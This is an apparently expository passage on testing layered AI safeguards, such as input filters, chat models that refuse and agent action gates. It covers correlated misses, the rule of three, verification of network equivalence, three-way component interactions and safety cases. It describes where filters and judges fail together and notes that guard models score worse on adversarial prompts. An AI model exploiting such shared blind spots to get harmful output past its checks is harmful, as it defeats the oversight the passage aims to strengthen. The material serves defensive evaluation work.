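Goel and colleagues applied the full version of their measure, which also uses the models' probabilities, to 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group that came from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers used only multiple-choice questions.

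More recent results on legal questions show the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so all 15 were wrong on 1.6%. If their errors had been independent, all 15 would have been wrong on only 0.003% of questions, even if each model had been wrong half the time.

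A system that blocks a request when any component objects needs only one component to recognise the harm, so the relevant figure is 98.4% rather than the majority's 84.3%. But it would also block every harmless request that any component wrongly flagged, and with 15 components there could be many.

### Measurements on safeguards

Few studies report how often harmful prompts get past both a filter and a chat model that can refuse. In the test by Rao and colleagues, the Aegis filter missed about four in ten of the harmful prompts that the chat model answered. To tell whether the two fail on the same prompts more often than they would by chance, a tester would also need the filter's miss rate on all the harmful prompts.

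Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, reports individual and joint miss rates, but for a different kind of safeguard. Yang tested gates for AI agents, which check an action such as deleting a database before the agent carries it out. One gate was a list of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were chat models that acted as judges. These are results for 560 actions that the gates should have blocked, with the disagreement rates calculated from Yang's counts:

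| Pair | Miss rates | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 10.7% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 21.4% |

The rules and the judge disagreed twice as often as the two judges did, but only a quarter as many harmful actions got past both the rules and the judge. A developer who chose the pair with the fewest disagreements would therefore have chosen the less safe pair.

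Yang also converts each joint miss rate into a number of independent layers:

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

where *g* is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates (for two gates, the square root of their product). Two independent gates give an *n* of 2. The two judges score 1.32, so the second judge adds much less protection than an independent gate would. The rules and the judge score 2.06.

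The evidence for the rules is weaker than that score suggests. Only seven actions got past both the rules and the judge, so the plausible range for *n* runs from 1.72 to 2.48. Yang formally tested whether the two were independent and could not establish that they were. The rules' performance also depended heavily on the subject. They missed 52.9% of the actions they should have blocked in a collection that the rule list wasn't written to cover. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the gates, so the results don't show how either pair would withstand an attacker.

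Difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured it. The remainder doesn't prove that the judges share a particular flaw, because a better measure of difficulty might explain more of it.

### When a model checks its own work

The least diverse arrangement is a chat model that also judges its own replies, and a filter built from the same base model may come close to it. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) used tests covering 491 concepts to study how often ten frontier models agree with themselves. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then tries to answer the new question. In others, it writes an example or an explanation, then judges whether what it wrote meets the original instructions.

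They compared this self-consistency with how often each model repeated clinical mistakes from a physician-validated set. The more self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy on medical exam questions. The fitted relationship implies about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake for a 0.1 increase in self-consistency, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

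The association comes from comparing only ten models, and the study can't show that consistency causes mistakes. Within a single model, the concepts it handled most consistently were not reliably the ones it got wrong more often, so a developer couldn't use the measure to find the concepts a model handles poorly.

Much of the association came from one test, in which the model gives an answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. This suggests how agreement could hide a fault. Suppose a chat model answers the paracetamol question with the daily limit but doesn't say when an overdose needs urgent care. If the same model then checks the answer, it may approve it for the same reason it left out the warning.

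### Can diversity reduce shared errors?

A developer might reply that a filter and a chat model don't have to be similar. The filter can come from another company, be trained on different labels, use a different design or check the reply instead of the prompt. Yang's rules support part of this argument. They were no more accurate than the judges, but they missed different actions.

Changing only the developer seems to help less. Pairs that included a judge from DeepSeek scored between 1.31 and 1.43 on Yang's scale, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for pairs of Anthropic judges. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, found something similar with AI systems that write and test software. They planted 46 faults in three small services. Tests written by a model in a fresh session, without the history of writing the code, caught more of the faults than tests written by the model that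 wrote the code. Using another company's model for the fresh session did not increase the number caught. What a checker knows may therefore matter more than who built it, though Sion and April's study was small and looked at software faults, not harmful requests.

Making a safeguard more accurate doesn't necessarily reduce joint misses either. Yang added rules about cloud services that cut the rule list's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, under a stricter definition of a miss, but the new rules caught none of the actions that any group of three judges had missed. By contrast, adding the original rules to a group of three judges caught 17 to 28 more actions, depending on the group, while adding the fourth judge instead caught 0 to 13 more.

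### Measuring joint misses

To compare filters on this basis, a tester needs a set of inputs that people have labelled as harmful. Suppose a developer runs a chat model and two candidate filters on 2,000 such inputs:

| | With filter A | With filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model misses | 200 | 200 |
| Filter misses | 120 | 200 |
| Both miss, if independent | 12 | 20 |
| Both miss, measured | 90 | 30 |
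| Disagreements | 140 | 340 |

Filter A is more accurate on its own and disagrees with the chat model less. But combined with the chat model, filter B would let through 30 harmful requests, compared with 90 for filter A. High disagreement isn't a good reason to choose a filter, since one that missed all 2,000 inputs would disagree with the chat model 1,800 times and stop nothing. The developer should compare the number of harmful requests that each filter and the chat model both miss, and then check how many permitted requests each filter would block.

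Reading a random sample of ordinary traffic is a poor substitute for testing on labelled harmful inputs. If one request in 1,000 is forbidden and both components miss the same 4% of those, a million requests contain 40 joint misses. Someone who read 10,000 of the requests that both components allowed would find fewer than one joint miss on average.

The choice of harmful inputs also affects the result. If the tester collects only prompts on which the components disagreed, the set contains no joint misses. As when judging conflicts, people who haven't seen either verdict should label the inputs, and the inputs should come from a source independent of both components.

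The tester must also decide how to count a response that neither allows nor blocks. In Yang's experiment, one judge, GPT-5.5, often referred cases for human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. The right choice depends on whether the system has a human reviewer to handle them.

Counting joint misses by subject shows where more diversity would help. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for the failures that components share and change the designs to prevent them, rather than relying on chance to make the components fail differently. If 20 of filter B's 30 joint misses were about medicines, the developer could add a filter trained on pharmacists' labels and test all three components on new medical requests.

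## Can tests of pairs certify the whole system?

Tests of pairs can support some narrow claims about a whole product, but they can't show that it is safe. A product might have six components: an input filter, a chat model, an output filter, a fallback model, a memory of past conversations and a search tool. Its developer could test every pair, fix every fault and still know little about how all six behave together. Any claim about the whole product needs extra assumptions, which depend on whether the claim comes from statistics, a mathematical proof or a rule for combining results about the parts.

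### What 10,000 requests without a conflict show

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 requests at random from real traffic, sends each one to the filter and the chat model, and finds no conflicts. Conflicts may still exist, because rare ones could be missing from the sample. If a share *p* of all requests causes a conflict, the chance that *n* independent requests contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

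(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a test finds no conflicts in n requests, the 95% upper bound on the conflict rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 10,000 requests, the upper bound is 0.03%. A service that handles a million requests a day could therefore have 300 conflicts a day and still pass this test about one time in 20.

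One conflict in the sample raises the bound to about 470 per million, and two raise it to about 630. After repairing the fault, the developer needs to run 10,000 new requests with no conflicts to bring the bound back to 300, because the repair was aimed at the original sample. Two components that disagree on 3% of traffic will almost never get through a sample without a conflict, so the rule is most useful for one narrow kind of conflict, such as a fault the developer has just repaired.

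A chat model's verdict on the same request can change between runs, but one run per request is enough for this test. Users also get one run each time they ask, so the sample includes occasional refusals at about the rate users would see them.

Independence is harder to achieve. Suppose that the 10,000 requests come from 1,000 conversations and that a conflict usually affects every request in the conversation where it occurs. The developer then has only about 1,000 independent observations, and the bound rises to 3,000 per million.

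The bound also covers only the pair that the developer tested. Six components that each gave a verdict would form 15 pairs. If the developer tested each pair on a separate sample of 10,000 requests and wanted 95% confidence in all 15 bounds at once, each bound would rise to about 570 per million. Together, the 15 bounds would allow about 8,600 conflicts per million. Sending the same 10,000 requests to all six components is much better. If no two verdicts conflict on any request, the bound of 300 per million applies to all the pairs together.

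### When the bound fails

The rule holds only if future requests resemble the sample. Suppose medical questions make up 0.1% of traffic, and the filter and chat model conflict on a tenth of them and on nothing else. The sample would contain about ten medical questions, and there is a 37% chance that none of the 10,000 requests would cause a conflict. If a pharmacy chain then adopts the product and medical questions rise to 30% of traffic, the conflict rate rises to 30,000 per million, 100 times the bound. Updating either component also invalidates the bound.

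Prompts produced by a fuzzer or a trained prompt writer don't count towards the 10,000, because they aren't drawn at random from traffic. The share of them that cause conflicts describes that search and can't be used as the rate for ordinary users. If a search of 10,000 prompts finds no conflicts, the rate in traffic is still unknown, and if it finds 500, that doesn't mean 5% of traffic causes them.

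Inputs that users choose on purpose aren't a random sample. A conflict may affect one request in a million on average, but someone who has found the wording that causes it can use that wording every time. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) reports that all ten guard models in the study scored worse on prompts from outside public benchmarks.

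Even with perfect sampling, the bound covers only conflicts, and a harmful request that both components allow causes no conflict. To bound the rate of harmful answers, people would have to read the product's replies to 10,000 random requests. If they could recognise every harmful answer and found none, the rule of three would again give a bound of 300 per million. If they could recognise only 80% of harmful answers, the bound would be about 375 per million.

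### Very low failure rates

The amount of testing grows in proportion to the reliability the developer wants to show. To show that the system gives at most one harmful answer per million requests, the developer needs three million labelled requests without a failure. Showing at most one per billion requires three billion, which a service with a million requests a day would need more than eight years to collect. People would have to label every reply, and none of the components could change in that time.

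Butler and Finelli (1993) examined this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A common target for critical aircraft functions is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000 computers.

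Butler and Finelli also rejected multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs to estimate how often they fail together, because confirming independence at very low failure rates would take an impractical amount of testing. If a filter and a chat model each miss one forbidden request in 1,000, multiplying gives a joint miss rate of one in a million. To confirm that rate, a developer would need about three million forbidden requests with no joint miss, and those results would make the multiplication unnecessary.

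A chat product may not need to be as reliable as flight software. To show that fewer than one paracetamol question in 1,000 is wrongly refused, a company needs to test only 3,000 random paracetamol questions, provided none of them is wrongly refused.

### Proving that two networks agree

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a region, including those that no tester would think to try. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, developed proofs of this kind for pairs of small neural networks, a technique known as differential verification. The networks *f* and *f*′ have the same structure and the same task, but different weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. Such pairs arise when a developer compresses a network by rounding its weights. The aim is to prove that:

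|*f*′(*x*) − *f*(*x*)| < ε for every *x* in *X*

Here *X* is the region of inputs and ε is the largest difference the developer will accept.

Paulsen and colleagues show why calculating each network's output range separately and comparing the two is a poor way to bound their difference. If *f*(*x*) = 2.1*x* and *f*′(*x*) = 2*x*, with *x* between −1 and 1, the first output lies between −2.1 and 2.1, and the second between −2 and 2. These ranges alone allow a difference of up to 4.1, with one output at its highest and the other at its lowest. But both functions receive the same *x*, so the difference is 0.1*x*, which is never larger than 0.1.

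ReluDiff preserves this connection by pairing each neuron in one network with its counterpart in the other and calculating limits on their difference, layer by layer. Each hidden neuron turns negative values into zero, which makes the exact difference hard to calculate, so the limits are sometimes wider than necessary. If the limits on the difference between the final outputs are within ε, the proof is complete. If not, the program tries some specific inputs, and any input whose outputs differ by more than ε disproves the claim. Otherwise, the program splits the region into smaller ones, where it can calculate tighter limits, and repeats the process until it gets an answer or runs out of time.

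The program proved 745 of 842 claims about networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, reading handwritten digits and recognising human activities. No rival tool proved more than 413. The two earlier tools the team examined couldn't even prove that a network gives the same output as an exact copy of itself.

#### From similar scores to the same verdict

Such a proof could be useful to a company that compresses its filter. Suppose the proof shows that the compressed filter's score is always within 0.02 of the original's. With a threshold of 0.5, the verdict can change only for prompts that the original scores between 0.48 and 0.52. If the original gives the paracetamol question 0.4, both versions will allow it.

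Proving that the verdicts always match is much harder. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) showed in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that checking whether two networks always choose the same category is coNP-complete. Every known method for solving coNP-complete problems can take exponentially longer as the problem grows. They also note that after a developer removes parts of a network, proving that it still matches the original across a large input region is "typically impossible", because the change always alters some results.

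They therefore require the second network to choose the same category only when the first is confident. If the first network gives a category at least 90% probability, that category's raw score exceeds every other by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If a proof shows that no raw score differs by more than 1 between the networks, this gap can shrink by at most 2, so the second network must choose the same category.

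Teuber and colleagues tested this on networks that classify sprays of particles at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Their program proved 77 claims, while a leading general-purpose tool proved 18. But for three of the networks, the proof covered only inputs on which the original was at least 99.99999% confident, which the team calls an extremely limited guarantee.

A similar guarantee for a filter and a chat model would be that the model refuses whenever the filter is very confident that a request is harmful. This would rule out some serious conflicts but would not cover the borderline requests where most conflicts probably occur.

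#### Why language resists this kind of proof

Researchers continue to improve the method. *SimCert* (2026) certifies that compressed networks behave like the originals, and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) compares several runs of one network, which is close to metamorphic testing. But in 2024 Teuber and colleagues still used aircraft and digit networks, along with the particle networks. The standard aircraft networks take five numbers as input and have about 13,000 weights, while a filter with 8 billion parameters has roughly 600,000 times as many.

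A filter and a chat model also don't have matching neurons to pair. Teuber and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less effective when two networks differ more, even if their structures match.

Specifying the input region is another obstacle. For an aircraft, an engineer can specify a range of speeds and distances. A language model turns each piece of a word into a long list of numbers, and a developer could specify a small range around each number in the paracetamol question. But most points in that region don't correspond to any words, and a paraphrase of the question may lie far outside it. Nobody knows how to define a region that contains every harmless question about medicine doses and nothing else.

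The policy is equally hard to express as a formula. Kästner, Kang and Apel observe in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) that people use machine learning because they lack a full specification of the right result. Differential verification avoids this problem by treating the original network as the specification, so a network proven exactly equivalent to the original would repeat all its mistakes.

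### Faults that need three components

Six components form 15 pairs and 20 groups of three. A fault can require all three members of a group, and tests of pairs will miss it.

Suppose a filter blocks anything that scores above 0.5, and it reads whatever the chat model reads, including notes from memory and pages from a search. These are its scores for the paracetamol question:

| What the filter reads | Score | Verdict |
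|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.40 | Allows |
| The question and an old note that a friend has seemed low | 0.46 | Allows |
| The question and a web page about overdoses | 0.47 | Allows |
| The question, the note and the page | 0.53 | Blocks |

The filter passes when tested with the memory and when tested with the search tool. The memory and the search tool also pass as a pair, because they can't block anything without the filter. The user gets a block notice only when all three are used together.

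Kästner and colleagues describe a real photo-captioning system with three learned components. One lists the objects it detects, another writes sentences that mention them, and the last chooses the best sentence. For a photograph of a teddy bear at a keyboard, the system wrote that the bear was sitting on a computer, although the picture showed no computer. When researchers corrected the list of objects by hand, the caption got worse, describing a person wearing glasses and holding the bear when there was no person in the picture.

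Repairing one pair of components may not improve the whole system. Other components may depend on the mistakes a component usually makes, so correcting those mistakes can cause new faults downstream. In a chat product, for example, a developer might loosen an input filter after finding that it blocks harmless questions. If the output filter's threshold suited the narrower range of questions that used to get through, the output filter might now block many of the new answers.

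Software engineers call this a feature interaction. In telephone systems, call forwarding and call waiting can each work alone but conflict over how to handle a call to a busy line. Kästner and colleagues report that engineers commonly inspect pairs of components for such problems. They consider this insufficient because the number of possible interactions grows exponentially with the number of components, and they also recommend testing the assembled system.

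*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) makes a similar argument about language models, and includes safety filters and refusal mechanisms among the components that affect one another. Neumann and Singh imagine an employee who has had a stressful day telling a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate service classifies the case as a crisis, the chat model writes a crisis response, and the case ends in a formal report. This is an illustration, and they don't measure how often such chains occur.

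A customer who buys a filter from one company and a chat model from another can test the two together, but may not see how either company changes the text before its model reads it. Neumann and Singh call for audits that trace how the components interact, because a test of the finished product shows that something went wrong but often not where.

### A theorem about combining safe parts

Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two safe components can form an unsafe system. The theorem represents each AI agent as a set of capabilities, with rules for which capabilities together make another one possible.

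The closure of a set *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything *A* can reach. To find it, we start with *A*, apply every rule whose requirements are all present, add the new capabilities, and repeat until nothing changes. The set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

Take a pharmacy with two agents. One can read patients' records (*r*), and the other can send email outside the company (*e*). The forbidden result is a leak of private records (*l*), and the only rule is that *r* and *e* together make *l* possible:

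- cl({*r*}) = {*r*}, which is safe
- cl({*e*}) = {*e*}, which is safe
- cl({*r*, *e*}) = {*r*, *e*, *l*}, which is unsafe

Spera's proof uses an example of the same form. The proof needs only one counterexample, so it shows that a combination of safe parts can be unsafe, not that it usually is. Spera says the mathematical observation isn't new and security researchers have studied similar combinations for decades.

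Testing each agent alone would miss the leak in the example, but testing the two together would find it. For pair tests to miss a leak, it must require three capabilities from three agents. Suppose outgoing email requires approval, which a third agent can give (*a*). If a leak requires *r*, *e* and *a* together, each pair of agents is safe but the group of three isn't.

Another of Spera's theorems lets us say exactly when pair tests are enough. A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set of capabilities that becomes safe if any one of them is removed. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when their combined capabilities include such a set. So safe pairs guarantee a safe group only if every minimal unsafe set within the group's combined capabilities is also contained in the combined capabilities of some pair of agents. A developer can check this condition only with a complete list of the rules, because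 a missing rule could hide an unsafe combination.

#### How far the theorem applies to filters

The theorem applies better to tools than to filters. In Spera's model, every subset of a safe set is safe, so removing a capability can never create a danger. That is false for a filter, because removing it can allow the harm it was added to prevent. The model also treats a capability as permanent once an agent has it, but a chat model may answer a request on one run and refuse it on the next.

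A developer could partly adapt the model by treating an unfiltered route as a capability. For example, if a fallback model receives blocked requests and no filter checks its replies, that route could complete an unsafe set, and the closure would show it. This adaptation goes beyond Spera's paper, and it still couldn't represent a filter that catches 93% of harmful requests.

Spera also examined 900 records of tasks that required several tools and found that 42.6% contained a step with more than one requirement. This suggests that joint requirements are common in such tasks, but it doesn't show that they often lead to harm. The records came from two collections. For one of them, a program inferred the requirements, and people checked only a tenth of the records. Spera works for Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on the methods, so an independent test would be useful.

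### The case for testing small combinations

Faults that need many conditions are possible, but they may be uncommon. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions it took to trigger each of a set of reported failures in ordinary software. One or two were enough for about 97% of the failures in medical devices and about 70% of those in a web server. None of the failures they studied needed more than six.

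These findings support combinatorial testing, in which a small set of tests covers every combination of two or three conditions without covering every combination of all of them. Suppose a tester wants to vary three conditions in a chat product. All the combinations would take eight tests, but four are enough to cover every pair:

| Test | Note from memory | Page from search | Long conversation |
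|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

For any two columns, the four rows include every combination of yes and no. The tests would miss a fault that occurs only when all three answers are yes. But test 4 would find the block notice that tests of component pairs missed in the paracetamol example, because the filter runs in all four tests. Combinatorial testing varies pairs of conditions while the whole system is running, whereas a test of a component pair runs only two parts. The evidence from Kuhn and colleagues therefore supports combinatorial testing more than it supports testing component pairs.

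The evidence may also not apply well to language models. The failures came from conventional programs, in which an engineer can often identify the conditions that caused a fault. A filter's score can depend on dozens of words at once, and a tester may not know which features of a request to list as conditions. Reported failures also leave out faults that nobody noticed, which may be the ones that require an unusual combination of conditions.

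Even in a small system, there are far more possible requests than anyone can test. With six components, this is a bigger problem than the number of groups. There are only 57 groups of two or more, so a developer could run 10,000 prompts through every group with 570,000 tests. Many of those groups wouldn't make sense as products, so fewer tests would be needed. With 20 components, there would be more than a million groups.

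### Combining evidence about the parts

Kästner and colleagues describe another way to deal with interactions, which is to combine the components' outputs by a rule that gives a safe result even when nobody foresaw the conflict. For example, when components of a self-driving car suggest different speeds, the system can always choose the lowest. Blocking a request when any safeguard objects follows the same principle.

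That rule makes some guarantees possible without testing every group. Let *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on be the shares of forbidden requests that each safeguard misses, and *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on the shares of permitted requests that each wrongly rejects. If any safeguard can block a request, then:

forbidden requests answered ≤ the smallest *m*

permitted requests rejected ≤ *r*₁ + *r*₂ + …

Neither limit assumes that the errors are independent. If a filter misses 7% of forbidden requests and the chat model misses 10%, at most 7% get past both. Testing the pair can lower this limit. Suppose a test finds that only 1.5% get past both. If the developer then adds an output filter that can only withhold replies, the system will miss at most 1.5% of the same requests. The developer can establish this limit without testing all three components together.

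The guarantee holds only if the new component doesn't interfere with the others. A component that shortens old messages could remove the sentence that led the chat model to refuse. A fallback model also breaks the guarantee, because it may answer a request that a filter has blocked. The upper bound on wrongful rejections grows with each safeguard, so evidence of safety from tests of pairs doesn't show that users will get the answers they should.

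In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao (2026) proposes software that would combine such evidence automatically. Each test result becomes a record of the property, how the tester measured it, the value, the evidence and the conditions under which the result holds. When a developer assembles a product, the software uses rules to calculate new records for the whole, and blocks the release if they don't meet a set policy.

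Recording the conditions would prevent some common mistakes. If a developer recorded that a filter was tested on single English prompts, the software could reject those results as evidence for a product that sends the filter whole conversations in German. Zhao also recognises that a property may need a new measurement after a component changes. For example, a data set may pass a simple check for personal information, but a model trained on that data still needs a test of how much it has memorised.

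The rules for combining values need more care. Zhao's example takes two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 and gives their combination the lower score, 0.6, as a conservative choice. Whether this is conservative depends on how the system combines the verdicts. Suppose the scores are the shares of harmful requests that two filters catch:

| Combination rule | Share the system catches | Is 60% a safe estimate? |
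|---|---|---|
| Block if either filter objects | 80% to 100% | Yes |
| Block only if both filters object | 40% to 60% | No, it is the best case |

Taking the minimum can also mislead for permitted requests, because when either safeguard can block, their wrongful rejections can add up. An automatic calculation would need a separate rule for each kind of error and each way of combining verdicts.

### What a safety case can cite

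A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for systems where failures can kill people. Pair tests can support individual claims within such an argument if the claim says what the developer tested and under which conditions:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The filter and chat model conflict on at most 300 requests per million, with 95% confidence | No conflicts in 10,000 random requests | The requests are independent, and neither the traffic nor the components change |
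| At most about 2% of forbidden requests get past both safeguards, with 95% confidence | Both missed 30 of 2,000 labelled forbidden requests | The labelled requests resemble the ones users will send |
| An added output filter won't raise that 2% | The same test, with the combination rule | The new filter can only block, and the other components receive the same text as before |
| The repaired filter no longer blocks most questions about medicine doses | New questions that played no part in the repair | The new questions cover the ways people ask |

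Suppose one request in 1,000 is forbidden. The second claim would then allow at most about 20 harmful answers per million requests. The safety case would still need a separate argument that 20 is acceptable, since a wrong answer about a medicine and a rude joke don't cause the same harm.

One confirmed conflict in a pair test is also enough to disprove a claim that two components always apply the same policy, without any assumption about traffic. But pair tests that find no conflicts can't support a claim that no three components interact badly. For that, the safety case would need tests of the assembled product, with the memory, search tool and fallback model switched on.
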